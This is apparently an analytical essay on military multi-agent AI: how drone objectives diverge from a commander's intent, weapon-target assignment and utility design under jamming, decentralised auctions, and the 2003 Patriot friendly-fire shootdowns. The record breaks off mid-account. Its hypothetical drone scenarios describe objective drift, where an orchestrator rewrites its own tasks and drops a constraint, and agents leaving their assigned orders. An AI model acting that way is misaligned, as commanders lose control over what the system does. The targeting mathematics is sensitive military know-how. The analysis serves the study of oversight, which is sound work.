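# When military AI agents optimise local objectives against the commander's intent

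## Commander's intent and the objectives machines pursue

A military multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs that work together on one task, with each member choosing at least some of its own actions. Examples include a flight of drones that divides up a search area and a set of software planners that hand tasks to one another. Each member pursues its own objective, usually a score to raise or a rule to satisfy. Taken together, these objectives may not match the purpose of the officer who sends the group out. Every member can then work as designed while the group does something the officer never wanted. The mismatch is hardest to correct when the machines lose radio contact or when an enemy tampers with what their sensors pick up.

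Armies faced a version of this problem long before they had computers. Human subordinates also lose contact with their commanders and find that their orders no longer fit the situation. In Western doctrine, the usual remedy is for commanders to tell subordinates the purpose of the whole operation as well as their own part in it.

### What an intent statement contains

The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines the commander's intent as a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. Subordinates should be able to act on it without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. It may have three parts. The purpose explains how the operation serves the larger force, and is broader than the reason given in the order itself. The key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of terrain,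 and subordinates can use them to guide their actions when the plan no longer fits the situation. The end state is a set of conditions that should hold when the operation ends, and it can cover the enemy, the ground and civilians as well as the commander's own troops. The whole statement should be a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

In mission command, the commander sets the intent centrally and leaves the method to subordinates. NATO's top-level doctrine, *AJP-01*, lists it among four enduring tenets. The idea goes back to the Prussian army, whose chief of staff Helmuth von Moltke held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The modern argument for mission command is mostly about information. No single person in a battle has enough information or time to make every decision, and the people on the spot often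 understand the situation better than headquarters.

U.S. Army subordinates are therefore "required, not just permitted" to use their initiative when they have no orders or their orders no longer apply. They follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the commander's intent and report when they can. Before acting, they consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. They call the commander first if time allows, but if they cannot reach the commander, they must depart from the outdated order on their own authority.

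The manual illustrates this with the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered the American paratroopers far from their drop zones, and small groups of them cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked the nearest enemy positions. These scattered attacks helped to create the buffer zone that the plan had called for ahead of the landings from the sea, although many of the men were far from their assigned locations. Armies choose such stories for their manuals because they ended well, so this one is little evidence of how often initiative succeeds.

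In an experiment that Shattuck and Woods described in 2000, company commanders received a battalion order that included the battalion commander's intent, and the researchers then changed the situation. The company commanders' actions matched the intent in only 34% of cases. A writer in Small Wars Journal adds that many commanders struggle to write an effective intent statement. Comparing a machine with the ideal subordinate described in the manuals therefore holds it to a standard that trained officers often miss.

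Commanders leave much of what they want unstated because people can infer it from shared training, law and custom. This background is hard to give to a machine. An officer told to take a hill, for example, will assume that the commander wants most of the company to survive.

### From intent to action

In an invented mission, a brigade commander orders a group of drones to open a river crossing. The purpose is to let the brigade cross before dawn and reach a garrison that the enemy has surrounded. The key task is to silence the guns that cover the bridge. In the end state, the bridge can carry tanks, friendly troops hold the far bank and the village beside the bridge is unharmed.

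The drones cannot use that paragraph directly, so the commander's staff or the engineers who built the system first turn it into a system objective, a formal measure of success for the whole group. This might be the number of enemy gun positions within three kilometres of the bridge that the group destroys by five in the morning. An orchestrator, the agent that splits an order into tasks, then divides the riverbank into sectors and assigns each to a sub-agent, the AI component that chooses actions for one drone. Each sub-agent has a local objective, in this case to destroy as many guns as possible in its own sector. That objective and the drone's sensor readings determine what the drone does. Neither the system objective nor the local objectives include the garrison or the village from the commander's paragraph.

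In a human chain of command, a commander can check whether subordinates have understood the intent. When Ulysses Grant gave William Sherman his part in the Union campaign of April 1864, he described the work he wanted done, left the method open and asked for a plan. Sherman's reply let Grant see whether Sherman had understood him. The U.S. Army also advises commanders to deliver their intent face to face where possible, so that subordinates can clear up specific points at once. A commander cannot check a drone's understanding this way if it reports only its score, because the score is based on the same terms as the formula and cannot show what is missing from it.

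The chain can fail in four places. The first is the objective itself, which may differ from the commander's intent. This difference is called the specification gap. Suppose that one enemy gun stands on the bridge. A drone destroys the gun and the bridge collapses into the river, so the count goes up by one but the brigade cannot cross. Better sensors would not have prevented this, because a drone with perfect information about the scene would have made the same strike. Part of the problem is that an end state identifies some outcomes as acceptable and leaves the rest to judgement, whereas a formula ranks every outcome the drones could bring about, including those that nobody on the staff imagined. A penalty for damaging the bridge would fix this case but would not help the village.

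An agent may also lack information. The brigade's engineers find that the bridge is mined and move the crossing two kilometres upstream, but a drone out of radio contact behind a ridge keeps clearing the old site. The commander would not object to the drone's objective, and one message would correct the error.

Falsified information is harder to deal with than a lost link. The enemy puts out inflatable guns, the drones use their munitions on them, and the orchestrator reports the crossing open while the real guns are still in place. A drone can detect that it has lost its link and switch to a preset behaviour, but when it looks at a good decoy, its readings appear normal. The enemy has also chosen the error to do the most damage.

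Finally, the objective may change during operation, which is called objective drift. For example, the orchestrator might rewrite the drones' tasks every half hour from its own summary of the battle. The original tasks included keeping the bridge intact, but by the third rewrite that condition is missing, and the drones begin to attack everything near the bridge. An inspection before take-off would have found nothing wrong.

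Any of these failures could leave the same wrecked bridge, so the staff could not tell from the wreckage alone whether to rewrite the formula, improve the radios, harden the sensors or stop the orchestrator from editing its own instructions. An investigator would need a record of the objective at launch and of each later change to it, the data each drone received, and an independent way to check whether those data were accurate.

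*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject differently. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this account, keeping control requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and subsystem goals that are in line with the higher goals and with each other. Missing and falsified information both fall under sensing. That is sensible in a general theory, but a military designer has reason to separate them, because measures against a weak signal may do nothing against an enemy's forged one. The capacity requirement also covers a problem that the four failures leave out, since drones can pursue the right objective and still fail to open the crossing because they run out of munitions halfway through.

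### Shared payoffs and rival scores

Theorists study missing information in a pure form as the decentralised decision problem. Several agents each observe part of a situation and choose their own actions, and they receive a shared payoff that depends on their combined actions.

Two drones with no radio link might have to silence the guns on opposite banks of a river within the same few minutes, or the surviving crews will destroy the bridge. Each drone can observe only its own bank, so the northern drone cannot find out what the southern drone observes, although the right moment for it to attack depends on that. Before take-off, the designers can give each drone a rule that links everything it might observe to an action. They have to choose the two rules jointly, since a good rule for one drone depends on the rule in the other. With a perfect radio link, the drones could pool their observations,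 and the problem would reduce to that of a single decision-maker with two aircraft.

Even the best pair of rules will sometimes fail where a fully informed controller would have succeeded. Separation causes that loss, so it is not evidence that anyone's objective was wrong. For the same reason, it would be unfair to judge a drone that was out of contact by what headquarters learned afterwards.

The decentralised decision problem also simplifies matters by assuming that the payoff is what the commander wants, that it stays fixed, and that nobody forges the observations. These assumptions exclude the specification gap, objective drift and falsified information respectively. The problem further assumes that all the agents have the same payoff, which is not true in the river mission.

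*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination from conflict. Miscoordination is a bad joint result among agents that share the same objective. Conflict, which the paper defines broadly, occurs when agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Agents share an objective only if their objectives are identical. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric objectives, but not identical ones. For example, if each drone's score counts only the guns it destroys, two drones with the same formula are rivals for every gun. If both scores depend on whether the brigade gets across, their objectives are identical.

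Hammond and colleagues think that common objectives will most likely arise where one party deploys several agents to solve a task jointly. A military drone group seems to fit that description, since it is all under one commander. But the orchestrator at the river scored each drone only on its own sector, so a drone in a quiet sector gains nothing by helping its neighbour. The commander has created a conflict of objectives among machines on the same side, and simple arithmetic with a few drones and targets can show how much this harms the group's performance.

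Designers have good reasons to divide things up this way. A single agent in charge of everything may face a problem too large to solve, and its failure would end the mission. When several agents learn from a shared payoff, it may be unclear which drone's actions opened the crossing. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Agents can also get in each other's way when they share an objective and each performs well alone. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American driving convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters created the conflict deliberately, and the models (versions of GPT-3.5) are old, so the result doesn't show how often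 such failures occur in practice.

The remedy depends on which of the two problems a drone group has. Agents that share an objective and can communicate can coordinate easily, because one can announce what it will do and the rest can adapt, and none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except in split-second decisions and where communication is impractical. Those exceptions cover a good deal of warfare, where the enemy targets radio links. Without a link, the agents need conventions fixed in advance. Soldiers already use phase lines and checkpoints on a map, partly so that units still have common reference points after they depart from the plan.

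Conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, because they pursue their rival aims more effectively. A commander is better placed to limit it than a government trying to restrain competing firms, because the same organisation controls all the scores and can change them. Neither better communication nor matching scores will fix the specification gap, since drones with identical objectives and perfect radios can still cooperate to bring down the bridge. Hammond and colleagues leave this problem, the alignment of single systems, outside their study.

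### Departing from an order

The drone that went on clearing the old bridge after the engineers had moved the crossing followed its order to the letter and contributed nothing to the operation. If its camera then picked up the brigade's leading vehicles upstream, under fire from a gun outside its sector, and it left the sector and destroyed the gun, it would have departed from its order. A lieutenant who did the same would have done what mission command demands, and one who stayed put might have to justify it. Misalignment therefore has to mean a departure from the commander's intent. An agent can be misaligned while obeying its order, and disobedience is only weak evidence of misalignment.

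Chin and colleagues observe that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Mission command deliberately uses this by having the commander give up control over the method to keep control over the result when the plan fails.

Whether a commander can extend that bargain to a machine is much less clear. The U.S. Army makes a subordinate's freedom depend on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, and tells commanders to adjust it for risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when, where and against what force may be used). It says that operations such as river crossings may need tighter control because many units have to coordinate, but it still expects initiative when the orders no longer make sense. A subordinate must judge whether leaving its sector would disrupt the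 wider operation and whether the move would further the intent. The drone is poorly equipped to judge either, because it is out of contact and can't readily estimate what the rest of the force is doing, and it has only a gun count to represent the intent.

So the drone may have left its sector only because the gun upstream was worth a point, in which case it helped the brigade by luck. It would then have left just as readily to attack an unimportant gun, leaving the vehicles without cover. The two flights look alike to an observer, so it is hard to tell initiative from drift in a test. If a designer forbids such departures, the group will keep following outdated orders whenever the situation changes, but permitting them lets any error in the objective do more harm. The officer in command answers for the outcome in both cases, since U.S. Army doctrine allows a commander to delegate authority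 but not responsibility.

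## Assigning drones to targets: a worked example

The orchestrator's job at the river is a standard mathematical problem called weapon-target assignment, which is to decide which weapons should attack which targets when any attack may fail. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a 1958 paper by A. Manne and cites a 1986 proof that it is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that finds the best assignment quickly in every large case. Engineers therefore settle for good assignments, and they often have the drones compute these among themselves.

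Each target has a value v, and each attacker has a probability p of destroying the target it attacks. A target survives only if every attacker fails, so the system objective W is

W = sum over targets of v × (1 − product over its attackers of (1 − p))

The group's score is the value of each target times the probability that at least one attacker destroys it, added up over all the targets. The formula assumes that strikes succeed or fail independently, and that the value of destroying one target doesn't depend on what happens to the others. It also leaves out the flight to the target. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) points out that classical versions pick the targets first and plan the trajectories afterwards, which keeps the problem manageable but often loses some performance.

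### Two drones and two targets

Suppose two drones carry one munition each. Target A is worth 10, target B is worth 6, and any strike destroys its target with probability 0.8. If the drones split up, the expected value is 8 from A and 4.8 from B, or 12.8 in total. If both attack A, they destroy it with probability 0.96, and the expected value is 9.6. If both attack B, the expected value is 5.76.

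The obvious local objective is the expected value of a drone's own strike. That is 8 for A and 4.8 for B whatever the other drone does, so both attack A. The group then expects 9.6, a quarter less than the 12.8 it would expect if the drones attacked different targets. A radio link would not help, because learning that the other drone has chosen A would not change either drone's values for the two targets. The drones' scores add up to 16, more than the group's 9.6, because each score counts the full value of A even when both strikes succeed.

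Larger groups can lose far more value. Ten drones with ten targets of nearly equal value would all attack the target at the top of the list, and gain about an eighth of the value they could have gained by spreading out.

### Paying each drone for what it adds

Under marginal-contribution utility, each drone's score is the system objective with its action minus the system objective without it. Once one drone is attacking A, a second strike there raises the total from 8 to 9.6 and so earns 1.6, while a strike on B earns 4.8. The second drone therefore goes to B. The first drone stays on A, where it earns 8, because switching to B would earn it only 0.96. This assignment is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no drone can raise its own score by changing only its own action. The only other equilibrium has the two drones swapped, and both equilibria yield a total of 12.8.

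This works because the subtracted part, the total without the drone, does not depend on what the drone does. Any switch therefore changes the drone's score and the group's total by the same amount. At an optimal assignment, no switch can raise the total, so no drone can gain by switching, and the assignment is an equilibrium. *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication* (2026) credits this result to Wolpert and Tumer (2001). Researchers who train agents by trial and error call this score a difference reward. An older name is "wonderful life utility", which *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) uses for each vehicle's payoff in a target-assignment game.

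A designer could get the same alignment by giving every drone the whole system objective as its reward, but each drone would then have to track the entire battle to work out its score, and the reward of a drone learning from experience would vary with strikes it had no part in. In the marginal contribution, the terms for all other targets cancel, so a drone considering A needs to know only which other drones are attacking A and how likely they are to succeed.

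In 2007, Arslan, Marden and Shamma formulated the vehicle version of the problem as a game and called for utilities that are local to each vehicle yet aligned with the global one. They treated the vehicles' negotiation mechanism as a second design problem, and the two-drone case shows why aligned utilities are not enough. Suppose both drones start on A and revise their choices at the same moment. Each would earn 4.8 on B against 1.6 on A, so both move to B. Each would then earn 8 on A against 0.96 on B, so both move back, and the cycle repeats. If they take turns, the switching stops after one move. It has to end eventually because every move raises the total and the number of assignments is finite.

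### Cutting the link

Now the enemy jams the radio before the drones have agreed on anything. Neither drone can observe the other's choice, so the designer has to decide what each should assume about the other. The usual assumption in this literature is that an unobserved agent is doing nothing. Each drone then computes its marginal contribution as if it were alone and gets 8 for A and 4.8 for B, so both attack A and the group is back at 9.6. With no information about others, marginal-contribution utility is the same as the crude own-strike score, so the repair fails when the drones lose contact.

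Fixed roles avoid this. Before take-off, the staff assign one drone to target A and the other to target B, and the pair's expected value is 12.8 without any messages between them. But if the enemy shoots down the A drone on the way, the B drone has no way to learn of the loss. It attacks B as planned, and the group's expected value falls to 4.8. Under the uncoordinated rule, the survivor would have attacked A, for an expected value of 8.

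Let q be the probability that the A drone never arrives, and suppose for now that the B drone does. The two rules yield:

- fixed roles: 12.8(1 − q) + 4.8q = 12.8 − 8q
- uncoordinated choice: 9.6(1 − q) + 8q = 9.6 − 1.6q

The two rules do equally well at q = 0.5. Fixed roles gain 3.2 when the A drone gets through and lose 3.2 when it doesn't, so the staff should prefer them as long as the drone is more likely than not to arrive. Dropping the assumption about the B drone doesn't change this, because both rules send the survivor to A if the enemy shoots down the B drone instead. The choice then depends on the chance of losing the A drone when the B drone survives, which is q if the two losses are independent.

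The even odds result from the numbers chosen. For two targets worth a and b, with a the larger, and a kill probability of p, the break-even probability is (b − (1 − p)a) / (pa). If B were worth 9, it would be 0.875, because leaving A to the other drone would sacrifice little value. With the original values and a kill probability of 0.5, it falls to 0.2, because a second strike on A is then worth having. Staff who know that one drone has the safer route should give it A. Fixed roles are then the worse choice only if even the safer drone will probably not arrive.

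Drones that run identical software and have no assigned roles can at least choose targets at random. If each attacks A with a probability of about 0.69, the expected value is 10.6 when both arrive and 7 when only one does. This is a compromise between the two rules, and it doesn't outperform either rule in the case where that rule does best. If someone can assign roles before launch, some pair of fixed roles always does at least as well as independent random choice.

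A better plan, where the terrain allows it, is for the B drone to wait and see whether A is burning. If it is, the drone attacks B. If not, it attacks A, and it doesn't need to know whether its partner missed or never arrived. When both drones arrive, the expected value is 13.44, higher than with fixed roles, because the second drone can attack A if the first misses. When the A drone is lost, the expected value is 8. However, waiting takes time, and the drone must be able to tell a wreck from a decoy or a smoke pot. Some drones in use in Ukraine carry preset salvo and succession rules for similar reasons. All such rules must account for the possibility that a silent partner has only lost its radio and is still flying.

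### The radar worth six

So far we have used the system objective as a proxy for the commander's intent. Now suppose that B is the radar that directs fire onto the crossing, and that the brigade cannot cross while it works. The staff took the target values from a standing list that ranks radars of this type below A's target type, and nobody changed the list for this mission.

| What the drones do | System objective | Chance that the radar is destroyed |
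|---|---|---|
| Both attack A | 9.6 | 0 |
| One attacks each target | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Both attack B | 5.76 | 0.96 |
| Lone survivor attacks A | 8 | 0 |
| Lone survivor attacks B | 4.8 | 0.8 |

While both drones are flying and in contact, the assignment with the highest score also gives the brigade a good chance of crossing, so a test with a working link would probably pass. If one drone goes down, the survivor compares 8 with 4.8, attacks A and leaves the crossing closed. As with the gun on the bridge, better information would not have changed the choice.

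Judging the plans by the commander's purpose also changes the comparison between fixed roles and uncoordinated choice. The break-even figure of 0.5 applies only to the score, which favours abandoning fixed roles once the A drone is more likely than not to be shot down. The staff should keep fixed roles at any level of risk if they are to serve the commander's purpose, because uncoordinated drones never attack the radar.

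The staff could raise B's value to somewhere between 10 and 50. Anything above 10 sends a lone survivor to the radar, and anything below 50 still makes a connected pair split up. This repair is easy with hindsight, but it works only while the radar matters, and a drone that is out of contact cannot learn that the engineers have moved the crossing beyond the radar's reach. No value for B can represent the fact that A is worth nothing to the commander unless the brigade gets across, because the formula adds the two values together.

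### Half of the best possible total

A two-drone case may turn out better or worse than the average battle, so theorists look for guarantees that hold in every case. The best known is Adrian Vetta's 2002 result that, under certain conditions, any equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total. The ratio between the worst equilibrium and the optimum is called the price of anarchy.

Under his conditions, an extra strike must never lower the total, and it must add less the more strikes there already are, a property called submodularity. Each drone's score must be at least its marginal contribution, and the scores together must not exceed the total. Marginal-contribution utility on the assignment formula meets all these conditions. The own-strike score breaks the last one, because the drones' scores added up to 16 when the total was only 9.6.

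The proof starts with any equilibrium and adds every strike from the best assignment. The combined strikes are worth at least as much as the best assignment, since extra strikes never hurt. Because of diminishing returns, the added strikes raise the total by no more than the sum of what each drone could have scored by switching to its strike in the best assignment. No drone could have raised its score by switching, or it would have done so. The drones' present scores add up to no more than the equilibrium total, so the added strikes can at most double that total. The best assignment is therefore worth at most twice the equilibrium total.

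In some cases the drones achieve exactly half the best possible total. Suppose targets X and Y are worth 10 each and every strike succeeds. The northern drone can reach both targets, but the southern drone can reach only X. The best plan sends the northern drone to Y and the southern one to X, for a total of 20. But if the northern drone has already settled on X, the southern drone can add nothing and doesn't fire. The northern drone would earn the same 10 at Y, so neither drone can gain by moving alone, and the total stays at 10. In the example with A and B, by contrast, every equilibrium is optimal, and the guaranteed minimum of 6.4 is far below even what the drones achieve without a link.

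The guarantee also depends on the second assumption in the assignment formula. Suppose the crossing opens only if both A and B are destroyed, and striking only one is worth nothing. If both drones are holding their fire, neither can gain by attacking alone, so the mission achieves nothing. Military objectives are often all-or-nothing in this way, which violates diminishing returns, so Vetta's guarantee of one half no longer holds.

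Designers can sometimes raise the guarantee above one half by choosing other scores. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) treats vehicles with equal kill probabilities and finds the scores with the best guarantee by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. When the kill probability is small, the choice of scores hardly matters because all the designs the paper compares have similarly high guarantees. This makes sense because a second weak strike on a target is worth almost as much as the first, so crowding does little harm.

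Jamming also changes which scores are best. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) distinguishes blind agents, which can't observe others but can be observed, from isolated agents, which also can't be observed. A drone with a jammed receiver is blind, and one whose transmitter has also failed is isolated. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) studies groups with both kinds of agent in set cover games, where one strike is certain to destroy a target and a second adds nothing. If such a group has at least one blind agent, marginal-contribution utility has the best guarantee of any score in the class. A designer who expects jamming therefore has little reason to look for a different score, at least when the munitions rarely miss.

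### What missing links cost

A second northern drone joins the example with X and Y. It can reach X or a third target, Z, which is also worth 10. Jamming has blinded both northern drones, so each may pick X, which is worth no less than its alternative. If both do, the southern drone, which can still reach only X, adds nothing, and the group gets 10 out of a possible 30. Each further blind drone with a target of its own can lower the fraction in the same way. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) shows that when k agents cannot observe the others and behave as if they were absent, the guarantee drops from 1/2 to 1/(k + 1), which approaches zero as k grows.

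*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) works out the effect for a simpler procedure. The agents choose once, in a fixed order, and each takes the action that adds most given the earlier choices it has learned of. With full information, this greedy rule also guarantees at least half of the optimum. When links are missing, the guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the largest set of agents that decide without learning of one another's choices. These bounds are tighter than the ones Gharesifard and Smith derived for the same rule in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information* (2017).

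Ten drones have 45 possible links, each carrying an earlier drone's choice to a later one. With all 45 links, the drones are guaranteed to achieve half of the optimum; with no links, the guarantee falls to a tenth. If the radios can carry only some of the links, Grimsman and colleagues found that the best design is usually to divide the drones into equal groups and link everyone within each group, with no links between groups. Two groups of five need 20 links and guarantee a third of the optimum. Three groups need 12 and guarantee a quarter. The researchers call the ranges between these steps dead zones, because adding links there does not raise the guarantee. Going from 20 links to 43, for example, leaves it at a third. A commander who restores one link at a time may therefore not improve the worst case.

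How much a commander should care about the worst case is debatable. For two drones, the guarantee is one half with or without the link, although cutting the link lowered the pair's result from 12.8 to 9.6. The three-drone example depends on an exact tie. If Y and Z were worth 10.1, the blind drones would spread out on their own and reach the optimum. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* calls the bad cases fragile for this sort of reason, and suggests that algorithms might exploit this fragility to do well despite failed communication. *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) reports experiments on uniformly random problems in which the price of anarchy was a poor guide to the equilibria that occurred. Agents that took turns choosing their best response also did unexpectedly well when they could not observe some of the others.

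Random problems are probably too easy a test, though, because targets in war are seldom random. They come in batches of the same type with the same listed value, and every drone on one side carries the same list. The loss in the example with A and B does not require a tie, either. It occurs at any value of B between 2 and 10, and reaches 40% of the optimum when B is close to 10.

*Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* also found that blocking observation between agents can leave a group with no fixed equilibrium. This can happen if a third drone joins the attack on A and B, and jamming leaves each drone able to hear only one other, in a ring. Each drone then prefers the target that the drone it hears is not attacking. With three drones and two targets, at least one drone always hears another that has chosen the same target. It switches, which gives the next drone a reason to switch,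 and the drones keep switching until they run out of time or fuel.

### Auctions, connected and split

Most working systems for dividing up tasks use some form of auction. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, described two that later work still uses as a baseline. In the simpler one, each drone bids its score for the target it scores highest. The drones tell their neighbours the highest bid they have received for each target, and an outbid drone drops the target and bids on another. In the second, each drone bids on an ordered bundle of tasks. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, both auctions converge to a conflict-free assignment of guaranteed minimum quality, even if the drones start with inconsistent information about the situation. In the example, both drones bid 8 for A, a tie-break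 rule gives it to one of them, and the other wins B with a bid of 4.8. The drones reach this assignment without a central controller, and its expected total score is 12.8.

The network may change shape during the auction, but information must eventually reach every drone. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes what happens when drones with short-range radios drift apart into "information islands". Each island holds its own auction and reaches its own consistent result. With targets A and B, if each drone is alone in its island, each is the only bidder, wins A and attacks it, and the group is back at 9.6. Liu and Zhang note that separate islands tend to choose the same distant, high-value task. When islands meet again, the usual rules compare the current bids and ignore the distance a drone has already flown. A drone that then loses its task may be too late for any other.

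Their own method plans during the flight and penalises tasks far from a drone's starting area. This is a soft version of fixed roles, since each drone keeps mostly to its own region without any messages. To cover for missing drones, the method lifts the penalty when no drone is attending to an urgent task. In simulated search and rescue with a radio range of 250 metres, the drones completed about 80% of tasks. That was about seven percentage points more than standard rules that also replanned in flight, and about 20 more than methods that settle the whole assignment before departure. However, the method required more messages and some wasted travel. The extra transmissions matter more in war than in rescue, because the enemy can use them to locate a drone.

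*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compares six allocation methods in simulations where four robots had to visit ten known places while messages went missing. In the trials where the robots had to agree on an allocation before moving, two methods produced stable allocations under every condition. In one, each robot predicts what a subset of its teammates will do and plans accordingly. In the other, each robot uses the same deterministic procedure to compute the whole team's assignment from its own data, then takes its own part. Three other methods, including a later version of the bundle auction, lost stability or failed to produce a usable allocation as communication got worse. The result supports fixing conventions in advance, but the robots all had the same list of places to visit, and two drones that compute the same assignment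 from different target lists can still choose the same target.

Long plans can also perform worse when messages are lost. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) finds that for two of these methods, the planning depth that minimised total travel fell from twelve tasks to two under packet loss. Keeping the twelve-task depth increased travel by 14% in one method and 7% in the other. The method that predicts its teammates still did best with deep plans.

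Standard auctions can also assign weapons poorly because only one bidder can win each target. If B were worth only 1, the best plan would be to send both drones to A for 9.6, but the simple auction would send one to B and get 8.8. Mammadov and colleagues instead let drones bid their marginal returns. In each round, the drones pool their bids and accept the highest, delete every other bid that involves the same weapon or touches the same target, then accept the highest that remains, and so on. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from the accepted bids add up, because each bid concerns different targets. With B worth 1, the first round sends one drone to each target, and in the second the drone assigned to B switches to A for a gain of 0.8.

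In simulations with up to 15 agents and 30 targets, this method usually needed one round of messages to reach an assignment that two older methods only approached after three to six. One of the two was the simple auction, which Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge is at an inherent disadvantage because it cannot assign more than one drone to a target. A more serious limitation for a jammed group is that each drone waits for all the others' bids before it acts. If the enemy shoots one down mid-round, the published procedure leaves the rest waiting indefinitely. The paper also assumes that a drone does not know how many others there are, so it is unclear how it could tell when it had heard from all of them. A time limit would be a simple fix, but drones that stopped waiting at different times could settle on different assignments. Every auction also accepts bids without checking them, so a captured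 drone could win A with a false bid and never attack it.

None of these methods changes the radar's value, since an auction allocates tasks using whatever scores the staff supply. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, comes closest to doing so. It extends the bundle auction to tasks whose value depends on whether another task has been assigned, or on when it is done. The staff could then give A no value unless a drone has been assigned the radar, and a lone survivor with one munition would attack the radar. But the condition depends only on the assignment, so with two drones it would be met as soon as one was assigned the radar, even if its munition then missed.

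## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Every target in the worked example was an enemy, so the drones could waste a strike but not hit friendly forces. Real weapons often have to distinguish friends from enemies with poor information and very little time. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar.

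Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station for the crew, and launchers. In 2003 its computer sorted radar tracks by fixed rules that engineers had written, and it did not learn from experience. Patriot is much simpler than a trained agent, but the evidence about its failures is unusually good because British and American inquiries published their findings.

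Patriot has two operating modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked with the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to direct each step of an engagement.

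### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, as the second Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. The crew's display showed a symbol indicating that one was coming straight at them.

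The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, but it received no reply. It was using Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, and the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery did not have the codes for it loaded. A power failure might have prevented a Mode 1 reply too, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

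The battery may have lacked the codes because it was hard to contact. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

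The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the track met every criterion. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed, but they believed the symbol and thought a missile would hit them if they didn't fire.

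Neither crew had broken its rules. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners had set these without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries. An aircrew could use the procedure for failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

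### The F-16

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a U.S. Air Force F-16. The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found in its review of Patriot's performance that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

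This time a real anti-radiation missile was heading for a Patriot radar, and an American pilot had fired it. The battery had locked on to the aircraft as part of its defensive routine, but the pilot took this as a sign of attack. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes an F-16 pilot complaining that "those guys were locking us up on a regular basis."

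### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone switched a launcher back to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system engaged anything.

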